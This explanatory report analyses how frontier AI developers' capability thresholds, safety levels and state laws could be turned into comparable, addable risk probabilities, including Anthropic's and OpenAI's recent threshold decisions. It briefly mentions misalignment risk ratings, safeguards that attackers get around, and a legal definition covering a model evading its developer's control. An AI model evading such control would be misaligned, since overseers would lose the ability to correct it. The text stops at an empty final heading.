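# Converting AI Developers' Capability Thresholds and Safety Levels into Risk Probabilities That Can Be Added

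## What developers state and what an addable probability is

A few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Since 2023, many of them have published policies that describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards they would then add. These policies seldom give a probability of catastrophe, so the combined risk from all the companies' models is hard to work out, even if each company calls the risk from its own models acceptable.

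Anthropic, itself a developer, makes the same point in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which says that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers and that the risk from the whole ecosystem is what matters to society. To see how small risks can add up, suppose (the figures are invented) that ten firms each ran a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing the same kind of disaster. If those chances did not overlap, the public would face a yearly chance of about one in a hundred, a level no firm had called acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the field has not settled how to measure AI risk so that the figures stay comparable and show how risk accumulates across developers.

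### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

A developer safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and handling severe risks from its most advanced models. The evaluation group METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, surveys the existing policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and says they aim to keep risk "at an acceptable level". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and twelve had done so by December 2025. The practice began voluntarily but now has some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers by what models can do.

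Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe a model ability that, once reached, obliges the developer to act, usually by adding safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting rules if-then commitments. Its example is that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, control how people may use the model and monitor that use in real time. Some firms group the safeguards into named safety levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Many also promise to halt deployment or development if they cannot implement the safeguards.

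Developers test a model to decide whether it meets the "if" half of the rule, but the tests are not always conclusive. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show it had, and they switched on the stronger safeguards as a precaution. An outsider therefore cannot conclude from a firm's activating a safety level that the model has the dangerous ability, because the firm may only have been unable to rule it out.

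METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the industry's association, compares them with thresholds for computing power, estimated risk and harmful outcomes. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. Estimated risk is the quantity people care about, but nobody can yet measure it well. Developers settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. That was a reasonable choice for a company deciding when to add safeguards, but it is the main source of difficulty for anyone trying to calculate total risk.

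### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The standard account of the difference comes from three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. For the purpose of adding, the definition needs a period as well:

risk = P(at least one incident of severity *s* or worse occurs within period *T*)

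Older industries state their limits as the probability of a specified harm per unit of time. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Some analysts prefer expected harm, which multiplies the probability by the size of the damage. Expected harm is useful, but it can give a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one the same value, so it does not measure how probable a catastrophe is.

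A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, without specifying a probability or an amount of harm. Whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Two equally capable models can carry quite different risks if one is available only through a monitored service and the other can be downloaded and altered by anyone.

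This is why Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds the "more principled" of the two. A risk threshold directly concerns harm to people, so a company cannot spend its effort on an ability that turns out to be harmless. It also measures different dangers in the same unit, so a company can hold its cyber risk and its biological risk to the same expected number of deaths. Capability thresholds written separately for each danger may unintentionally correspond to very different levels of risk.

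The same researchers concede that risk thresholds are much harder to evaluate. Past incidents are few, so the estimates have to lean on models and expert judgement. The events of most concern are rare and extreme, which is where risk estimation does worst in any field. Knowledge also sits in separate places: companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers. And a firm that must stay under a numerical limit has a motive to produce a low number, with plenty of uncertainty in which to find one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a division of labour. Companies should choose a risk threshold, work out with a model of the possible harms which abilities would push risk above it, and write those abilities down as capability thresholds for everyday use. (How much weight risk thresholds should carry in real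 decisions is a separate dispute.)

If firms had followed that recipe, each capability threshold would have a probability behind it that an outsider could ask for, and the conversion would be fairly easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked for this when it scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. It found no framework that expressed the tolerated risk as a combination of severity and probability. A few put a figure on the harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum in dollars, but did not state the highest probability of that harm the firm would tolerate. No framework demonstrated that its pairs of thresholds and safeguards keep the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, below a stated limit. The study scored written commitments and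 did not examine internal practice, so a company may hold estimates that it has not put in its framework, but an outsider would still have to get the probability from somewhere other than the threshold.

Developers sometimes rate the level of risk itself, usually in words. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. These ratings form an ordinal scale, which ranks levels of risk without giving the size of the steps between them. Readers can tell that Anthropic's estimate rose, but not whether the probability doubled or increased a hundredfold.

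Suppose five firms each report that their latest model has not reached the threshold for biological weapons. Nobody has attached a probability to any of these thresholds, so the five reports are as compatible with a combined risk of one in a million as with one in fifty.

### Four conditions for adding

Even if firms gave numbers, an analyst could add them only if they concerned the same event, covered the same period and started from the same baseline, and if the analyst knew how far the firms' risks overlapped.

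Adding risk probabilities requires a reference event, one defined harm whose probability the analyst estimates for every firm. California's bill and New York's RAISE Act both use a definition that could serve, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers' frameworks share no such definition. Of those that quantify severe harm at all, one sets the level at more than a hundred deaths and another at thousands. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that even thresholds that sound alike can measure different things. In cybersecurity, one large developer's threshold depends on what the model can do, and another's on how much additional harm to expect from it, so the same model could cross the first and stay below the second. The event also needs a geographic scope, and Koessler and colleagues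 suggest that this may have to be the whole world, since developers sell their services everywhere.

Risk figures are simple to add once they all refer to the same event, as in American rules for rocket launches. These rules used to set three limits, each of 30 in a million, for the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined, which is roughly their sum. One limit could cover all three because the rules expressed the consequences of each in the same terms and for the same launch. AI developers' thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons have no such common measure.

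A risk probability needs a time period, which is easy to overlook and which capability thresholds do not specify. A one per cent risk per year is different from a one per cent risk over the whole time a model stays in use. Koessler and colleagues observe that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year period could miss the harm that the threshold exists to prevent. A longer period captures more of the harm, but the risk is harder to estimate, particularly when models change as fast as they do now.

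Differences in baselines distort a total more than either of these. The baseline risk is the probability of the reference event if the AI models in question did not exist. Criminals attack computer networks without AI, so only part of the total is attributable to the developers. That part comes from uplift, the increase a model causes in attackers' success, the number of their attempts or the damage they do. Many firms instead reason about marginal risk, the change in probability from adding one model to a stated background, and they choose different backgrounds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frontier safety frameworks compare a new model with AI systems already available rather than with a world without them, although some name a fixed point such as the tools of 2021.

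If five firms have equally capable models on the market, each can correctly estimate that its own model adds almost no risk to a world that already contains the other four. The five estimates then sum to almost nothing, even though removing all five models together might reduce the risk a great deal. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same mechanism over time: if each new model is only required to be not much riskier than the last, the absolute level of risk can rise without anyone detecting it. Marginal estimates may therefore be sound for a single firm's decision but useless for calculating total risk by addition.

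Two firms' risks overlap, or are dependent, when the probability of both occurring differs from the product of their separate probabilities. This can happen because a single incident would count against both firms, as when an attacker plans with one company's model and writes malicious code with another's. It can also happen because the risks share a cause, such as a trick for getting past safeguards that works on several models. Attackers can also switch suppliers. If one firm refuses a request and a rival's model answers it, the refusal has moved part of the risk rather than removed it. This fits the observation by Anterola and colleagues that a company's safety measures are less effective when others do not adopt comparable ones. Analysts can still calculate a total despite considerable overlap if they can estimate the overlap, but if it is unknown they can calculate only a range.

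An analyst can settle the event and the period by defining them, without gathering new evidence. Re-estimating every firm's figure from a common baseline requires evidence about what attackers could do without AI, and judging overlap requires evidence about how attackers choose and combine models. Most of this is evidence that no single company has.

The work therefore starts with reading each firm's claims closely enough to see which harm, comparison and safeguards they refer to. The next step is to fix one reference event, with its period and baseline, for all firms. The analyst then has to convert each claim into a probability, using numerical bands that stand in for verbal ratings and levels, causal models of the risk pathway (the chain of events that leads from a model's capability to actual harm), or forecasts from people with relevant knowledge. It makes sense to add the figures only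 after these steps, and then to check them.

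## Reading each firm's framework for what it claims

An analyst who wants to convert a firm's claims into probabilities starts by listing those claims. For each framework, the analyst notes which ability the threshold describes, how much harm the firm has in mind, and whether the firm judges the model with or without safeguards. The analyst also needs to know whether the judgement covers one model or the whole company, and whether the firm says how likely the harm is.

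The version matters, because firms revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still classifying a model by the thresholds in its existing *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached its third version in September 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* dates from February 2025, and the *Risk Management Framework* of xAI, now SpaceXAI, from August 2025. Any of the last three may have changed since, so their rows in the table are better evidence of how such thresholds work than of what binds each firm in late 2026.

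| Firm and version | One biological threshold | Harm in view | Before or after safeguards | Scope | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a team now needs to develop a novel weapon | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Before | One model, though periodic Risk Reports cover all public models | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Before | One system | None |
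| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | "Severe scale", with no figure | Before | One model | Implied by "expected harm", with no figure |
| Meta, February 2025 | "Critical": the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Devastating, large-scale harm, with no figure | After | One model in its planned deployment | None |
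| SpaceXAI, August 2025 | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | After | One model | "Non-trivial", with no figure |

The last column has no numbers. The other columns matter almost as much, because they determine whether any figures two firms might produce would describe the same thing.

### Similar names for different tiers

Firms use "critical" to mean different things. OpenAI defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Both levels describe the model before safeguards, so a Critical model can still reach customers if its safeguards are good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity, and would need stronger safeguards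 for release. Meta's 2025 framework used "critical" only for a model whose risk the company could not mitigate in the planned deployment, and Meta promised to stop developing any such model.

If Astra's safeguards work, the model is Critical under OpenAI's definition but below critical under Meta's. An analyst who gave every "critical" model the same probability would treat a well-guarded model as though it had no safeguards.

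Meta's definition also requires that a model "uniquely" enable the attack. On a literal reading, if a rival's model offers an attacker the same help, neither model meets this condition, and each firm could stay below the threshold. The threshold therefore has the same problem as the marginal estimates in the previous section.

Even within one firm's framework, the difference in risk between tiers is hard to express as a single multiplier, because it depends on the size of the attack being counted. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a model that helps novices make known weapons. Its Critical threshold concerns a model that enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new agent, or that can run the whole process of making one without people. The world has many more novices than experts, but a new agent could kill far more people than a known one. Most of the added risk may therefore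 come from the ability OpenAI calls High if the reference event is an attack with 50 deaths, but from the ability it calls Critical if the event is an attack with a million deaths.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower biological thresholds are fairly close, since both concern people with a basic technical background and weapons that already exist. But Anthropic does not name a baseline for its threshold, whereas OpenAI compares the model's help with what the tools available in 2021 could offer.

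The upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI compares the threat to a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That class includes smallpox, but also anthrax, which does not spread readily between people. Anthropic's threshold covers only weapons that could cause an event on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model that helped an expert design a lethal but non-contagious agent might therefore cross OpenAI's upper threshold but not Anthropic's.

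Anthropic has also changed its own definition. In its February 2026 version, the upper threshold applied to a model that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the capability requirement is, by most readings, stricter. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities must be able to use the model in place of a world-class specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would have had to recruit if it had only the AI models of 2023. A probability that an analyst had fitted to the February wording would therefore not apply to the May wording.

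Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The biological one comes closest in form to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but the company gives no figure for the probability or size of that harm. It also covers attackers with low to medium resources in a single level, so it probably includes part of the range that OpenAI and Anthropic each divide into two levels.

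The five firms' biological thresholds do not fit neatly into the types in the Frontier Model Forum's brief. OpenAI and Anthropic set straightforward capability thresholds. Google DeepMind words its threshold like a risk estimate, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and works back to the model, and SpaceXAI measures how a model behaves with its safeguards on.

The frameworks also differ in scope, which is easier to miss. Most thresholds apply to one model at a time, while Anthropic's Risk Reports assess all the company's public models together, along with some used only internally. If Anthropic's figure covered the whole company and another firm's covered only its newest release, the sum would leave out the other firm's older models, which customers may still be using.

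### What became of Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic has dismantled the numbered scale that once made its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) look like the easiest claims to convert. In the first version of its policy, published in 2023, a level described both a model and the safeguards around it. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for each next level in advance, saying that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels.

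Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, ended the use of ASLs for future models because the company found that listing the controls for future capability levels was too rigid. Anthropic now prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. It still uses the term ASL for its current protections. The ASL-3 protections, for example, include classifiers that screen conversations, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures.

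The same rewrite separated Anthropic's plans for itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which earlier versions had combined. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Its reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

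The industry-wide recommendations are the more relevant half of the policy for estimating probabilities. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using its products or by stealing the model. This argument concerns the change in probability after safeguards, so it comes closer to a risk threshold than anything in the ASLs did. But the policy doesn't quantify "significantly" or specify a period for the harm.

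When a firm's plans fall short of its recommendations, an estimate should start from the plans, because the residual risk depends on the safeguards the model actually has. At the upper weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, a demanding level in a scheme from the research organisation RAND, intended here to hold off even well-resourced attackers. Its own plan at that threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to such threats early. This plan is a minimum, and Anthropic may well do more.

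Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. These apply to models capable enough to automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures. In other situations these commitments do not require a delay, though the company says it might pause anyway. Anthropic's residual risk therefore depends partly on other firms, so an analyst cannot estimate it in isolation and then add it to theirs.

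### The numbers that frameworks do contain

Several frameworks contain figures that could be mistaken for risk probabilities. SpaceXAI's looks most like one. Its 2025 framework allowed the company to deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (requests for help with things like biological weapons). The 1 in 20 is a limit on a benchmark score, the share of test questions that get past the safeguards.

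That score is very different from a probability of harm, which could be higher or lower. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one answer with a probability of about 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a question will often refuse the next, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher for a skilled attacker. But one answer falls far short of a working weapon, and very few users want to build one. The same framework set a limit of one in two on the rate of dishonest answers in a test called MASK, and that limit is no closer to a probability of catastrophe.

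OpenAI's figures for deaths and dollars only describe how bad an event must be for its framework to apply.

Anthropic's numerical threshold for automated AI research has been awkward to apply even as a measure of capability. One of its two tests is whether models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed this threshold. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

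The two figures measure different things, however. Anthropic had clarified in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was steady or slowing. This could happen if other sources of progress were declining. Mowshowitz may still be right that the threshold should have been counted as crossed. But the dispute is about how to define a rate of progress, and settling it would not give the probability of a disaster.

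### The Mythos 5.2 decision

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its label for the upper weapons threshold.

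The evidence came largely from exercises in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

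However, no team's report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. That weakness is directly relevant to CB-2 because such judgement is much of what a world-leading specialist would bring to a team.

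The time saved had almost doubled while feasibility remained low, so Anthropic had to decide what the combination meant. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Earlier decisions had already been close. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That finding might have met the capability part of the threshold's February wording, which covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams. Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short, "with some uncertainty".

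An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion about that model but found the evidence for it limited. Most of that evidence was the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated task, designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources the model had, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outside groups access to assess other risks.

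What can a reader infer about probability from the decision on Mythos 5.2? Let *C* mean that the model really does have the CB-2 ability, and let *H* mean that someone uses it within a year to cause a catastrophe with a novel weapon. Then:

P(*H*) = P(*C*) × P(*H* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*H* | not *C*)

Anthropic's decision suggests that the company thinks P(*C*), the probability that the model has the ability, is below 50%, though it has not said how sure it would need to be before declaring the threshold crossed. The decision gives no information about P(*H* | *C*), which depends on attackers and defences as well as on the model.

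Two readers can accept everything Anthropic announced and still reach very different estimates. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reader puts P(*C*) at 1 per cent and P(*H* | *C*) at one in 100,000, while the other puts them at 20 per cent and one in 100. The first half of the formula then comes to one in ten million for the first reader and one in 500 for the second, which is 20,000 times as high.

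The second half of the formula is also above zero, because a model below the threshold may still help a well-resourced team a good deal, as Anthropic says in its comment on Mythos 5. The CB-2 decision also doesn't apply to known weapons. That risk falls under the lower threshold, which Anthropic already treated earlier Mythos models as having crossed.

A reader can reasonably infer only a ranking from the decision. Anthropic thinks the model is less capable than one that would cross CB-2, and the exercises suggest that it is more capable than its predecessors. A model that has not crossed a threshold may still have extra safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections aimed at both weapons thresholds for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower one. The decision covers both Fable 5.2 and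 Mythos 5.2, whose risks probably differ because they have different users and safeguards.

### Why firms still prefer capability triggers

The best argument for relying on capability thresholds is that a developer can test for a capability before release, when it can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Evidence about actual harm comes later, and for the worst harms, too late to be useful.

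OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the advantage. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By August 18, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

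The whole process took 25 days, and OpenAI never had to estimate how many criminal groups would try to use Astra, how many would get past its safeguards, or how much damage they would do. If the rule had depended on the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, the company would have needed all three estimates. Outsiders can also check a capability finding much more easily than a firm's private estimate of what attackers intend, because they can, at least in principle, run tests on the same model.

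An early trigger is less useful if the firm has not decided what to do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore had to work out much of its response to Astra as the evidence came in.

The argument from testing is also weaker for some abilities than for others. A tester can observe whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, but whether it can replace one of the world's few hundred leading weapons specialists is mostly a matter of opinion, as the Mythos decisions showed. In February, Anthropic (2026) similarly admitted that ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

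Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between the models it had tested and a capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because evaluation methods were not advanced enough to predict the size of the buffer with confidence. If developers cannot reliably measure the distance to a threshold, outsiders are unlikely to be able to convert that distance into a probability.

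Capability triggers are easiest to defend when a firm has worked out how the capability would lead to harm and can show its reasoning. SaferAI, the organisation behind the December 2025 scoring by Stelling and colleagues, assessed this under the heading of risk modelling. It checked whether a firm had built and published models of how harm could occur in each risk area, and whether it had a defined method for building them. It also checked whether the firm used the results of adversarial testing to update the models, prioritised the most severe and probable scenarios, and had outside experts validate the work.

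SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks between 8 and 35 per cent across all the criteria. A framework that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so the firms could improve a good deal by copying one another. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI assessed with one that requires each Risk Report to specify how models might cause catastrophic harm and to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards.

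## Fixing one event, period and baseline for all firms

Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns events on the scale of COVID-19, while SpaceXAI's 2025 framework starts at about a hundred deaths. If each company estimated the probability of the harm it had defined, the sum would not be the probability of any one event. An analyst therefore has to write one specification and estimate every firm's risk against it. The specification sets the severity of the event, the harms that count, the period, the models covered, the safeguards assumed, and the world used for comparison.

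### Severity cut-offs in law

Legislators have already done part of this work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

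New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments became law in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

This cut-off is worth borrowing because large developers in California must already publish how they assess whether a model could pose such a risk, so they should have relevant evidence. Incidents with 50 deaths are also less rare than pandemics, so analysts have more past cases to work from. But the number has no special scientific basis. An earlier version of the Californian bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

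The drawback is that some firms' thresholds concern much larger harms. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet the legal definition but be far less harmful than the events OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds address. A firm could correctly conclude that its model adds almost nothing to the risk of a pandemic without having shown much about the risk of the smaller attack.

An analyst also cannot easily scale one probability to the other, because the ratio between them depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths increase. If every tenfold increase in deaths made an attack ten times rarer, an attack with more than 5,000 deaths would be a hundredth as likely as one with more than 50. If each tenfold increase made it only three times rarer, the larger attack would be a ninth as likely. AI could also change this relationship if it helps most with the largest attacks.

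It is better to estimate two events separately, for example an incident with more than 50 deaths and one with more than a million. The first event includes the second, so adding their probabilities would count the larger incidents twice.

The legal definitions also restrict how the harm comes about. A weapons attack counts if the model gave expert-level assistance, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, or if the model was evading the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang directed a model through every stage of an attack on a hospital network, the attack could fall outside the definition however much damage it did. An analyst who wants to estimate the total risk from AI should use the severity figures from these laws but not their restrictions on how the harm is caused.

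In November 2026 California announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so its rules may change. An analyst should therefore write the chosen cut-off into the specification rather than just refer to "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it.

### Deaths, money and rights violations

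In California and New York, an incident qualifies if it passes either the limit for deaths or the limit for money. This avoids putting a dollar value on every injury, but the resulting probability mostly reflects whichever harm is more common. Suppose a firm's yearly risk is 1 per cent for a billion-dollar cyberattack and 0.01 per cent for a biological attack with more than 50 deaths (these figures are invented). Doubling the biological risk would raise the combined probability only from about 1.01 to 1.02 per cent.

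Another method is to weight each harm and add up the expected losses. Ziosi and colleagues list weighted sums among the established ways of combining risks, but they find little research on whether such methods work for frontier AI. Choosing the weights is a serious problem, because reasonable-looking cut-offs can imply very different ones, even though nobody offered them as a way to value a life. Dividing the money limit by the casualty limit gives $10 million per death in SpaceXAI's framework and $20 million per casualty in the state laws. OpenAI's limits of thousands of deaths or grave injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars suggest a figure closer to $100 million.

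The dollar value assigned to a death can reverse a comparison between firms. Suppose one firm runs a 1 per cent risk of a cyberattack that causes a $10 billion loss, and another runs a 0.01 per cent risk of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. The first firm's expected loss is $100 million and the second's is one death. At $10 million per death, the firm with the cyber risk looks ten times as dangerous. At $100 million per death the two are equal, and at any higher value the firm with the biological risk looks worse.

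Violations of rights fit even less well. Discrimination usually consists of many separate decisions rather than a single incident, and the probability that AI contributes to at least one unlawful decision somewhere in a year is surely close to 100 per cent. Adding that probability to the others would dominate the total, while giving almost no information about how many people suffered or how badly. Ziosi and colleagues note that some of these harms are hard to score even roughly, and that a model's performance does not reveal them.

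Standards for other industries also allow trade-offs, under a principle called "globally at least equivalent". An organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. An AI company could use this principle to justify a higher risk of biological attack by pointing to a fall in online fraud. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, and a single total would hide such a risk.

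The sensible course is to keep separate totals. An analyst can add the probabilities of deadly incidents across firms, do the same for large property losses, and report rights violations as numbers of people affected. Counting only people killed is slightly narrower than the legal definition, but it avoids disputes over which injuries are serious. New York's act usefully excludes falls in share value from property damage. Without that rule, a minor incident could count as a billion-dollar loss because share prices fell.

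### What the European code asks for

California's SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but not a probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by asking signatories to estimate their systemic risks as well as describe how harm could happen, but it does not require numbers.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code lets a company express its risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form. One signatory could call a risk "moderate", another could call the same risk unlikely but high in impact, and a third could give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. All three would be following the code, but only the percentages could be added to other firms' percentages, and only if they covered the same event and period.

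The risk tiers don't help either, since signatories define them mainly by what models can do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks for methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define the state of the art for estimating or modelling risk, and that specialists have not agreed on one. Companies may also decline to follow the code and show in other ways that they comply with the law (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

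The code requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin covers improvements to the model after testing, abilities that the tests failed to bring out, and safeguards that users get around. It is prudent for release decisions, but it could distort a total. If some firms build the margin into their published estimates and others apply it afterwards, the figures are not comparable. If every firm builds it in, the sum will be too high by an unknown amount. The analyst should ask for each firm's best estimate, with its uncertainty stated separately.

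### Converting between periods

A year is the most convenient period for adding risks across firms. California already requires large developers to review their frameworks at least annually, and a yearly figure can be compared with the limits used in other industries. The main objection is that an attacker may need several years to make a weapon. The specification can partly address this by counting harm that occurs during the year, regardless of when the attacker received the help. A model that a firm withdrew two years ago would still contribute to this year's risk if an attacker had used it or kept a copy.

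Analysts will often have to convert a figure that covers a longer period. If the yearly probability is *p* and stays the same, the probability of at least one event in *T* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

Solving for the yearly figure gives:

*p* = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/*T*)

A 10 per cent probability over ten years therefore becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 per cent a year. Simple division gives 1 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes, but the gap widens for larger probabilities. A 50 per cent probability over ten years is about 6.7 per cent a year, while simple division gives 5 per cent.

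The assumption of a constant rate matters much more than the choice between these formulas. AI systems are improving quickly, so the risk in the tenth year could be very different from the risk in the first. Suppose the underlying rate doubled every year and still produced a 10 per cent probability over the decade. The probability would be about 0.01 per cent in the first year and about 5.1 per cent in the last, if the event had not already happened. Using the constant-rate figure of 1.05 per cent for the first year would overestimate that year's risk a hundredfold. The conversion puts figures into the same unit, but an analyst who needs the risk for a particular year must also estimate how it changes over time.

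### Which models and which safeguards

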